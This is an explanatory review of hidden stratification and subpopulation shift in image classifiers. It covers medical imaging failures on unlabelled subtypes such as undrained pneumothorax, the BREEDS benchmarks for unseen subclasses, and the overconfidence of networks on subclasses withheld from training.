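# Hidden stratification and subpopulation shift: how a learned label extends to subclasses it was not trained on

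## Coarse labels, subclasses and kinds of shift

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. The labels are usually broad. "Dog" covers Labradors, Chihuahuas and a few hundred other breeds. "Pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) covers large collapses and slight ones, in patients with and without treatment. A broad label like this is called a coarse label, and each distinct kind of case inside it is a subclass, whether or not anyone has marked it in the data. Most subclasses are unmarked. Almost anyone can tell a dog from a cat, but naming the breed takes time and some expertise. People may not even know beforehand which subclasses exist, as *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) pointed out.

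A classifier trained only on coarse labels may do well on some subclasses and badly on others, and its overall score won't show the difference. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples was a chest X-ray model that did much worse on collapsed lungs when the image showed no chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. In subpopulation shift, a related problem, the mix of subclasses changes between training and use while the coarse labels stay the same. Both problems raise the question of how far a label learned from some kinds of case extends to others, and how this affects decisions based on the label.

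### How a classifier learns a label

Training starts from examples that people have labelled. The classifier, nowadays usually a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights), computes a probability for each possible label. A loss function turns that probability into a penalty. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label: a network that puts 0.9 on "dog" for a photograph of a dog incurs a penalty of about 0.11, and one that puts 0.1 there incurs 2.30. The training procedure then changes the weights in small steps so as to lower the average penalty over all $n$ examples,

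$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation.

Every example counts once in that average, so a subclass's influence on the weights is proportional to its number of examples. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) construct a case where each coarse label has one common and one rare subclass, and the rare one makes up a share $\alpha$ of the label. They prove that for some data of this form, as $\alpha$ approaches zero, so does a simple linear classifier's accuracy on its worst subclass. A different boundary, fitted to the worst subclass instead of the average, would classify nearly everything correctly. The proof shows that average-driven training can fail almost completely on a rare subclass, but because the data were built for the purpose,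 it doesn't show that such failure is common.

A network can be divided into two parts, as *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) does. The layers before the last turn the input into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer uses a set of weights to combine those features into one score per label. The softmax function converts the scores $s_k$ into probabilities that add up to one, $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, so scores of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat" become 0.88 and 0.12. The network outputs the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A mistake on an unfamiliar breed could come from either part. The features may miss what the new breed shares with other dogs, or they may capture it but the last layer gives it too little weight.

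A network's confidence is useful only if it matches how often the network is right, a property called calibration. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. They found that the deep networks of the time were overconfident. However, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the most recent image models at that time were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less when conditions changed.

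### Rare, absent, or split later

Suppose a photo app learned "dog" from thousands of photos of Labradors and a few dozen of Chihuahuas. The Chihuahuas are in the training data but have little influence on what the app learns. Real datasets have similar imbalances. Researchers use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to train classifiers of hair colour. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images, or 0.85%, show blond men.

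A classifier can still do well on a subclass that is outnumbered in training. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated how an idealised classifier would perform after training on each of many mixes of four groups. A perfectly balanced mix gave 92.1% accuracy on a balanced test. A tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%, including some that were substantially unbalanced.

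Now suppose the app learned "dog" only from poodles and terriers, and its owner photographs a Dalmatian. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses this example to introduce its benchmarks for unseen subclasses, which have no training examples even though their coarse label was in training. A developer who knows that Chihuahuas are scarce can count each Chihuahua photograph fifty times. That doesn't work for Dalmatians because the training set has no photographs of them, so how the classifier labels them depends on what it learned from other dogs.

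In the third situation, label splitting, no new kind of input appears, but an existing label is divided into narrower ones. Suppose a self-driving car's software has the label "bus". When the company expands to another city, its engineers decide that school buses need their own label. Lin and colleagues point to this change between two versions of Argoverse, a driving dataset, and to a similar one in the street-scene dataset Mapillary, where "sidewalk" was split into "sidewalk" and "driveway". The labels on the old training images are still correct, but they are no longer specific enough.

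Let $\alpha_g$ be the share of subclass $g$ in the training data, and $\beta_g$ its share in the data the model is used on. A rare subclass has a small $\alpha_g$ and causes trouble when $\beta_g$ is larger. An unseen subclass has $\alpha_g = 0$ and $\beta_g > 0$. When someone splits a label, the list of labels changes, but $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ may be equal for every subclass.

Papers use the term "subpopulation shift" in different ways. In *WILDS*, a collection of tests drawn from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) use it only when all groups occur in training and just their proportions change. They use "domain generalization" for unseen groups. Santurkar and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for unseen groups. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the term for both cases, which they call "attribute imbalance" when a group is rare in training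 and "attribute generalization" when it is absent. They also include class imbalance, where one coarse label is much more common than another, and spurious correlation, where a cue accompanies the label in training without defining it, such as a watery background behind a seabird. A classifier that relies on such a cue has taken a shortcut.

The broad usage is more practical because the line between rare and absent subclasses is blurry (two Dalmatians in a hundred thousand photographs are almost none). But the distinction matters when interpreting experiments. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods and found that existing methods help with some types of shift and not with others. So a method's success on rare subclasses is only weak evidence that it will work on absent ones.

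### What an average conceals

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs of dogs, 900 from familiar breeds and 100 from breeds that were missing from training. If the classifier answers "dog" for 95% of the familiar ones and 50% of the new ones, it gets 855 + 50 = 905 right, an overall accuracy of 90.5%.

Three measures describe this result:

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
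| Average accuracy | correct answers divided by all answers | 90.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | accuracy on the subclass or group where the classifier does worst | 50% |
| Seen-unseen gap | accuracy on trained subclasses minus accuracy on unseen ones | 45 percentage points |

The average depends on the mix of photographs as well as on the classifier. The same classifier would score 94.6% if new breeds made up 1% of the photographs and 72.5% if they made up half. Different patterns of error can also produce the same average. A classifier that recognised every familiar dog but only 5 of the 100 new ones would still score 90.5%, as would one that was 90.5% accurate on both groups.

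Experiments have produced gaps of this size and larger. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks of the time on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in their worst group, so a check on the training data would not have revealed the problem.

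The justification for worst-group accuracy is that overall accuracy is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, so it is lowest when every example comes from the worst group. In the dog example, no mix of the two groups can bring accuracy below 50%, provided that accuracy within each group does not change.

That condition often fails, because groups have subclasses too. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one existing training method had the best worst-group accuracy on the original data by a small margin, but lost about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed. Similarly, 50% accuracy on new dog breeds could mean 90% on Dalmatians and 10% on a hairless breed.

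*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) warns that adding groups can only lower the worst-group figure, and that small groups make it erratic. If the 100 new-breed photographs are divided into 20 breeds of five each, and the classifier has a 50% chance of being right on every photograph, the probability that at least one breed scores zero out of five by luck alone is 47%. Averaging over the three worst groups, as *Stylized Meta-Album* recommends, makes the figure somewhat steadier. The seen-unseen gap is steadier still because it compares two large pools, but it hides differences within each pool, so it can be zero even when the result on one breed is very poor.

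All these figures are also misleading when every test image is a dog, because a program that answered "dog" to everything would get a perfect score. Proper tests include other labels, but even then worst-group accuracy is incomplete. Yang and colleagues found that it trades off against worst-case precision. A label's precision is the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share for any label.

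Calibration can mislead in the same way as accuracy. Suppose the classifier reports a confidence of 0.905 on each of the 1,000 photographs. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, since 90.5% of its answers are right, but on the new breeds its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 40.5 percentage points. Guo and colleagues sensibly suggest that a doctor should take over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low, but here that safeguard would never trigger on the new breeds, where it is needed.

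### Whether the label applies, and whether its consequence does

People mostly use labels to decide what to do. A hospital system marks a scan "pneumothorax" so somebody treats the patient urgently, and a moderation system marks a comment "abusive" so the platform removes it. The action, score or permission that a system ties to a label is the label's attached value.

When a new subclass appears, we have to decide whether the label applies to it and, separately, whether the value attached to the label should apply to it equally. Suppose a café has a "no dogs" rule. A guide dog is a dog, and a classifier that failed to recognise one would be making an error, but it doesn't follow that the café should turn the guide dog away. Better recognition doesn't help with this, because a classifier with a seen-unseen gap of zero would apply the ban to every guide dog. Similarly, the school bus was always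 a bus, but the engineers wanted a separate label because they had reason to treat it differently.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people's judgements about what to do follow from their judgements about whether a label applies, by a rule of the form "if the label applies, then act". They wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three factual features. For each code they gathered 2,000 images or snippets of text, and 20 people judged each item in each of two conditions. In one condition, people weren't shown the rule and said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if any feature was. In the other, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

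Logically the two procedures should agree, but the share of people whose answers amounted to "violation" differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. People were consistently more lenient when they judged directly whether the rule was violated. The difference persisted when the researchers told the first group what setting the items came from, so missing context does not explain it. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt because a wrongful finding of violation may harm someone, whereas a factual error only misdescribes the world. Models trained on the factual answers therefore predicted too many violations in all four settings. They lost about as much accuracy as they would have if 20 to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted.

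The participants were online crowdworkers, many of the features were matters of degree, such as whether a dog counts as large, and no subclass was missing from anyone's training. So the experiment is good evidence that membership and consequence are separate judgements, but it doesn't show how far they diverge for a kind of case that nobody considered when writing the rule.

Most experiments on subclasses measure only whether the label applies. Santurkar and colleagues score whether a classifier puts an unseen subclass under the right coarse label. The measures that Yang and colleagues list, from worst-group accuracy to calibration error, all compare a prediction with a correct label, and they penalize a missed Dalmatian as much as a missed Labrador. To study the value attached to a label, an experimenter would have to ask people what the system ought to do for each subclass, then score the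 system's actions against their answers.

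## Medical image classifiers that fail on unlabelled subtypes

Hidden stratification is easier to study in medicine than in most fields, because doctors know many of the subclasses and how much each matters. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, both deep in the lung and near its edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspected that a classifier does worse on a subclass that is rare, often mislabelled in the training data, visually subtle, or missing a shortcut that helps the classifier with the rest of the label. They used three methods to look for such subclasses in X-rays of hips, limbs and chests.

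### Listing the subclasses in advance

In schema completion, an expert writes a fuller list of subclasses and labels the test images with it. The training images do not need new labels, which saves a great deal of work. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, did this for 643 hip fractures from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. An existing classifier detected 98.1% of them (its sensitivity), but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of fractures that were subtle on the image. These rates imply that it missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

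Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this supported two of the causes they suspected, rarity and subtle signs. The evidence for rarity is weaker. Subtrochanteric fractures, which occur lower down the bone, were even rarer, at 5% of cases, yet sensitivity on them was 0.957, not significantly below the overall figure. But there were only 29 of these fractures, so one miss changes the sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

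Results on MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", are harder to explain by rarity. They are reported as AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.91 overall, but it was 0.98 for images showing surgical metalwork, which made up 11% of cases, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%.

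The labels are a better explanation. A radiologist who rechecked the images found that the original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. The network had therefore been trained on many worn joints labelled "normal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, and they doubt that this particular failure matters clinically. If they are right, some of these labels recorded whether a finding needed attention rather than whether it was present.

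Schema completion can only cover subclasses that the schema's author thinks of, and labelling all of them may be impractical. The list of subclasses can also go out of date when a new disease appears or a new treatment changes how patients look on an X-ray.

### Working back from the mistakes

In error auditing, an expert looks for something that the images a classifier gets wrong have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. Many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test images for chest drains and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, and precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

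The exact size of the gap is uncertain. If all three AUCs used the same comparison images, the overall AUC would be the weighted mean of the other two, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. The reported figure is lower, and the paper doesn't explain why. It is more certain that the classifier does worse on undrained cases, since the audit had already found such cases among its misses.

It is also unclear how much of the performance gap comes from the classifier using drains as a shortcut. Cases with drains were more common, easier to see and better labelled, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues gave as reasons to expect better performance on them. A cleaner test would be to erase the drain from an image, or add one, and check whether the classifier's score changes.

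The network does worse on the cases that most need urgent attention, those without a chest drain. A drain shows that somebody has already found the collapsed lung and treated it, and a treated pneumothorax is usually benign, whereas an untreated one can kill.

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to move suspected pneumothorax to the front of the reading queue, and the classifier catches 90% of drained cases and 50% of undrained ones. Of 100 cases in the same 80:20 mix, it catches 72 drained and 10 undrained, for an overall sensitivity of 82%. Half of the untreated patients therefore stay in the ordinary queue, while 72 of the 82 correct alerts are for patients who already have a drain. Even a perfect classifier would move both treated and untreated patients to the front, unless the hospital prioritised a narrower category than "pneumothorax".

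An audit depends on the auditor noticing a pattern, and it can easily miss a rare but dangerous subclass. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried k-means clustering, which groups images with similar features. They split the test images within each coarse label into two to five groups and looked for a pair with very different error rates. This worked well on the pneumothorax images, where 84% of the low-error group had drains, compared with only 17% of the high-error group. It failed on MURA, where the low-error and high-error groups had similar rates of metalwork (26% and 29%) and degenerative disease (8% and 12%).

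Clustering finds a subclass only if the features set it apart, and an expert still has to work out what the images in each group have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only groups of more than 100 images, so they could not find a very rare subclass as a separate group. Sohoni and colleagues later made clustering part of training in a method called GEORGE.

A retrospective study of Harrison.ai's software gives good evidence that pneumothorax detectors need not fail in this way. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, which is on the company's website, reports AUCs of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest. The study treated a difference of more than 0.05 in AUC as clinically significant, and performance was statistically non-inferior in every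 subgroup tested. By comparison, the ChestX-ray14 network's AUC on undrained cases was 0.10 below its overall AUC. However, the Harrison.ai study covers only the subgroups that the researchers chose to test.

Choosing those subgroups is difficult because the obvious patient categories may not be the ones in which the classifier fails. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a classifier of breast X-rays and found no significant association between missed abnormalities and either race or breast density. The classifier missed more cases of architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after the researchers adjusted for density, race and age.

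### Diseases that were missing from training

The subclasses discussed so far could appear in training, even if nobody had labelled them. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when some subclasses are missing from training. They used CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays, and treated "any disease" as the coarse label. They kept three common findings in training: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air). They left out six others, including pneumothorax, fractures and lung lesions.

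They then compared networks that had different access to the withheld diseases. One learned from all the images with every disease named. Another had the same images but not the names of the six withheld diseases, although it still learned that those images weren't healthy. A third had no images of those diseases at all. The test was to tell images with any disease from images with none, and the AUCs were as follows:

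| Training data | Test images with only the three familiar diseases | Test images with only withheld diseases |
|---|---|---|
| All images, all diseases named | 0.962 | 0.957 |
| All images, six diseases unnamed | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| No images of the six diseases | 0.968 | 0.937 |

Removing the names made no difference on the withheld diseases, but removing the images lowered the AUC by 0.020. The loss was 0.035 in a separate statistical comparison in the same paper. When a withheld disease appeared alongside a familiar one, the third network still reached an AUC of 0.997, presumably because the familiar disease was enough to show that the patient was ill.

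Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to classify unseen diseases as "no disease". Their figures support a milder claim, since an AUC of 0.937 means that an image of an unseen disease usually still scored above a healthy one. But AUC measures only ranking, and a hospital needs a cut-off score. If unseen diseases score lower than familiar ones but higher than healthy lungs, many could fall below the cut-off while the AUC is still high. The paper gives no miss rate at a fixed cut-off, so the danger to patients is unknown.

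Shi and colleagues also tested whether the features contained information about the withheld diseases. They used 200 labelled X-ray studies to fit a small classifier that predicted from the features whether any withheld disease was present. Its AUC was 0.870 with features from the network that had never trained on those diseases, and 0.875 with features from the network trained with all the labels. The classifier may have scored well partly by separating sick patients from healthy ones, since the comparison images included healthy lungs.

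Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with real new patients in *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs*. At Google Health, they trained a network to label chest X-rays "normal" or "abnormal" using about 250,000 images from Indian hospitals. The images predated COVID-19, and the team removed every known case of tuberculosis from them. The network's AUC was 0.95 and 0.97 on two tuberculosis datasets, higher than the 0.87 it reached on ordinary patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Its AUC was only 0.68 and 0.65 on COVID-19 patients at two Chicago hospitals.

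The poor COVID-19 result does not show that the network failed on an unseen subclass, because the network had learned to detect abnormal X-rays but was scored against a laboratory test for the virus. In the two hospitals, 24.9% and 31.5% of the patients without COVID-19 had some other abnormality on their X-ray, and correctly calling those images abnormal counted as errors. Nabulsi and colleagues add that many people with COVID-19 have normal X-rays, which no image classifier could be expected to flag.

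In a Korean study, *COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial detector from the company Lunit on 80 patients with COVID-19 and 92 without. The detector's initial training data included 6,903 X-rays with pneumonia, but its makers had not specifically trained it on COVID-19. Its AUC was 0.714 when the virus test defined the correct answer and 0.790 when the standard was pneumonia visible on a CT scan, a more detailed type of image. Specialist chest radiologists scored almost the same, 0.701 and 0.784, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the X-rays. The detector raised more false alarms than the radiologists, correctly clearing 55.2% of patients without pneumonia while they cleared 67.2%.

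Scores also depend heavily on who is in the comparison group. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-learning algorithms for the interpretation of chest radiographs*, tested how well Lunit's detector could identify the 182 people with pneumonia among 279 people with COVID-19. The AUC was 0.921, but differences between the groups made the task easier. The median age was 73.5 in the pneumonia group and 32 in the other group, and more than half of the people without pneumonia had no symptoms. Hospitals had used portable X-ray machines for 89% of the pneumonia group and 29% of the others, which could also act as a shortcut. Among patients who also had a CT scan, the AUC was 0.749, although only 16 of them did not have pneumonia.

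These results suggest that a detector trained on older kinds of pneumonia could often recognise the new one, at roughly the level of specialists reading the same images. They don't show how performance differed between the new kind and the older ones, because none of the three COVID-19 studies compared COVID-19 pneumonia with ordinary pneumonia from the same hospitals. If a hospital had responded to a correct "pneumonia" alert by giving the patient antibiotics and a bed on an open ward, it would have exposed other patients to the virus.

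### Searching for hidden groups without metadata

Hospitals often lack the information needed to check each subclass. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to evaluate every relevant subset separately, and says that the US Food and Drug Administration expects this before approval. Such evaluation requires metadata about each image, such as the patient's age or the type of scanner. Recent work tries to find, without this metadata, the groups that a classifier handles poorly.

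Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, adapted a clustering method called DOMINO. It groups images using features from CLIP and the predictions of the classifier under test. CLIP is a general network trained to match pictures with captions. To check the method, they added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, each correlated with the disease label, and recorded only one. The clusters revealed the drop in accuracy that the unrecorded mark caused.

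They then applied the method to a classifier for detecting enlarged hearts in unaltered X-rays. Accuracy was around 90% in most of the 15 groups but below 60% in some. Dividing the same images by 20 recorded attributes, such as sex, age and other illnesses, produced no group with accuracy that low. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, the method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which another classifier was only 5% accurate.

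The low accuracy on the skin-lesion group was probably less harmful to patients than it sounds, because nearly all the errors were false alarms. An accuracy of 5% on 738 images means about 701 errors, of which at most 17 can be missed cancers and at least 684 were false alarms. The method also sorts images partly by the classifier's own predictions. In a dataset where nearly every lesion is benign, a group of images that the classifier called "malignant" will almost always have low accuracy. Some of the low-accuracy groups in the chest X-rays could likewise be collections of borderline predictions rather than kinds of patient. When Bissoto and colleagues checked what the images in each group had in common, they found that the skin-lesion groups matched visible traits such as colour and size, but the chest X-ray groups matched none of the recorded attributes well. A doctor would therefore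 know that the classifier was failing on some chest X-rays, but not which kinds of patient were affected.

In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed for groups that a doctor could interpret. Their system, CAPRA, predicts named attributes from the image, such as age band or image quality, and uses a small set of images with real metadata to correct the confidence of those predictions. When they combined it with five existing methods for training on groups, across three datasets, worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. On chest X-rays, however, the best worst-group accuracy, 77.7%, came from a method used without CAPRA, and adding CAPRA lowered it to 74.5%. CAPRA also shares the main weakness of schema completion, which is that someone must choose the attributes beforehand, so it has no category for chest drains unless someone lists them.

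Clustering on a network's features may miss some failures. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that training teaches networks to discard technical differences between images, including some that cause errors. They instead grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each image contained. The classifier's AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and label mix, sometimes nearly twice as much. But that test pooled images from four datasets, so the groups may partly reflect which hospital an image came from. When Halimi and colleagues analysed the external datasets separately, they still found groups on which the classifier did poorly, but its performance on images with the most unusual detail profiles was worse than average in some datasets and better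 in others.

These methods can only sort images that a hospital already has, so searching a 2018 archive could not have revealed a classifier's weakness on COVID-19 pneumonia. To estimate how a classifier will handle a kind of case that doesn't exist yet, researchers have to withhold a known kind from training, as Shi and colleagues did with their six diseases.

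## Benchmarks that test coarse labels on unseen subclasses

Collections of everyday photographs have thousands of named subclasses, so researchers can withhold many more than the six diseases in the chest X-ray experiment. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) ran an early test in an appendix to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They chose 25 coarse labels, such as "bird", "fruit" and "musical instrument", from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. They took networks trained on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes and refitted the last layer to output one of the 25 labels. They then tested the networks on subclasses of these labels that occur only in a larger version of ImageNet, with about 22,000 classes. The networks did noticeably worse on these than on the subclasses they were trained on, and no network design stood out from the general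 trend.

The paper shows the size of this gap only in a graph, but an earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), gives figures for two smaller tests. One used CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs with 20 coarse labels and five subclasses under each. Hendrycks and Dietterich withheld one to four subclasses per label from training. On average, the network chose the wrong coarse label for 59.7% of images from withheld subclasses and 13.2% of images from subclasses it was trained on.

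The other test used computer icons and withheld some subclasses from training, such as ducks from "bird". Three networks scored only 57.5% to 60.0% on the withheld subclasses. The same designs scored 97% to 98% when the test icons were new versions of icons from the training set, such as a redrawn football. Hendrycks and Dietterich took these higher scores to mean that the networks had enough data. That check is lenient, though, because a redrawn football may look almost the same as the old one.

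The trained and unseen subclasses in the ImageNet test came from different parts of the collection, so differences in how people gathered the photographs could account for some of the gap. BREEDS avoids this problem by taking all its subclasses from the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes.

### How BREEDS is built

ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a database that arranges the meanings of English words in a hierarchy, with "Labrador" under "dog" and "dog" under broader categories. This hierarchy is a convenient source of coarse labels, but Santurkar and colleagues found three problems with it. WordNet groups things by meaning, so it puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings" although they look nothing alike. It divides some categories much more finely than others (the branch under "dog" is 25 times the size of the one under "cat"). It also gives some entries more than one parent,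 so a photograph could have two correct labels. Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by hand, grouping categories by appearance and putting equally specific ones at the same depth.

They then chose a depth in the hierarchy and used each category at that depth as a coarse label for all the ImageNet classes below it, keeping the same number of subclasses under every label. Finally, they randomly split each label's subclasses in half, one half for training and the other for testing. In the Living-17 benchmark, for example, the training images for "ape" show gibbons and orangutans, and the images of unseen subclasses show gorillas and chimpanzees.

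Santurkar and colleagues made four benchmarks in this way. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network. Accuracies are percentages, and the last column is the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen subclasses, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Coarse labels | Subclasses per label, trained and unseen | Accuracy on trained subclasses | Accuracy on unseen subclasses | Gap |
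|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 and 10 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 29.0 |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 and 4 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 38.1 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 and 2 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 34.2 |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 2 and 2 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 46.3 |

Random guessing would score between 3% and 8%, so the network learned something that carries over to new subclasses. Its worst result, on Non-living-26, is about eleven times better than chance, but the network still got most photographs of unseen subclasses there wrong, after getting nearly nine in ten right on the subclasses it had trained on. Networks that did better on trained subclasses also tended to do better on unseen ones. Retraining the last layer on images of the new subclasses recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

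The gap was smallest on Entity-13, where the network saw ten subclasses per label. This could be because the training subclasses were more varied, because Entity-13 has the fewest labels to confuse with one another, or because its labels differ from those in the other three benchmarks. The four results aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Are the tests fair?

Coarse labels can be extended to new subclasses only if they make visual sense, so Santurkar and colleagues tested this with online crowdworkers. They showed each worker training images from two coarse labels, without naming the labels, and asked the worker to sort further images into the two groups. The workers were almost as accurate on unseen subclasses as on those in the training images.

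This is good evidence that the groups are visually coherent, but weaker evidence that people generalise better than networks. The workers had an easier task because they chose between two groups, whereas the networks in the table chose among 13 to 30 labels. Most adults have also seen a gorilla, so the "unseen" subclasses were new only to the networks.

The random split may also make the benchmarks too easy, because an unseen subclass often has a close relative in the training set. *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, the guide to the benchmark software, offers a more adversarial split that makes the training subclasses less like the test subclasses. Networks lost more accuracy on these splits. This matters because real gaps in training data aren't random. A subclass may be missing because it is rare, is expensive to photograph or, like COVID-19 pneumonia in 2018, doesn't exist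 yet, and such a subclass could easily have no close relative in the training set.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried several training methods that make networks less sensitive to small changes in an image. Some add random noise to the training images, some change their textures, and adversarial training makes tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. Many of these methods slightly improved accuracy on unseen subclasses, but sometimes lowered it on trained ones. The gains were much smaller than those the same kind of training brings on corrupted images. This is not very surprising, because training on noisy images of orangutans makes a network less sensitive to noise, but a gorilla differs from an orangutan in colour, build and face.

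### Confidence barely falls

Passing doubtful cases to a person helps with new subclasses only if the classifier is less confident on those subclasses. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested whether confidence drops in this way.

The evaluation used five datasets. ImageNet-25 has the 25 coarse labels from Hendrycks and Dietterich's test, with 383 subclasses in training and 3,872 unseen. Living-17 and Non-living-26 come from BREEDS. CIFAR-100 has 60 subclasses in training and 40 withheld. iNat-25 comes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Its coarse labels are 25 biological orders, with 3,427 species in training and another 3,427 withheld.

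On each of the larger datasets, they trained AlexNet (2012), ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two more recent designs, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T. On CIFAR-100 they trained only AlexNet and ResNet-18. The networks started from random weights and learned only the coarse labels, so no earlier training could have exposed them to the withheld subclasses.

To measure calibration, Su and colleagues used expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the predictions into 15 bands by confidence and took the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each band. ECE is the average of those differences, weighted by the number of predictions in the band:

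$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in band $b$. A perfectly calibrated network has an ECE of zero.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on the other datasets. In each cell, the first figure is for trained subclasses and the second is for unseen ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE (points) |
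|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 6.2 → 33.8 |
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNat-25 | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

Across all the designs, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-25 and the two BREEDS tests, and by 7 to 13 points on iNat-25. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. On unseen subclasses in Living-17, for example, ResNet-50 was right 57% of the time but its average confidence was 84%.

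The accuracy results are also an independent check on BREEDS. The gap on Living-17 was 32.4 points, close to the original 34.2. On Non-living-26 it was 38.6 points, smaller than the original 46.3 but still large.

Confidence was also less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones on unseen subclasses. On ImageNet-25, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time for trained subclasses, but 78% for unseen ones. So if a system answered only when the network was confident and sent the other images to a person, many more errors would get through on unseen subclasses, even if it sent the same share of images.

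Every figure comes from a single training run. Su and colleagues repeated the training from different starting weights and got similar calibration gaps. But they withheld the same subclasses each time, so this doesn't show how much the results depend on that choice.

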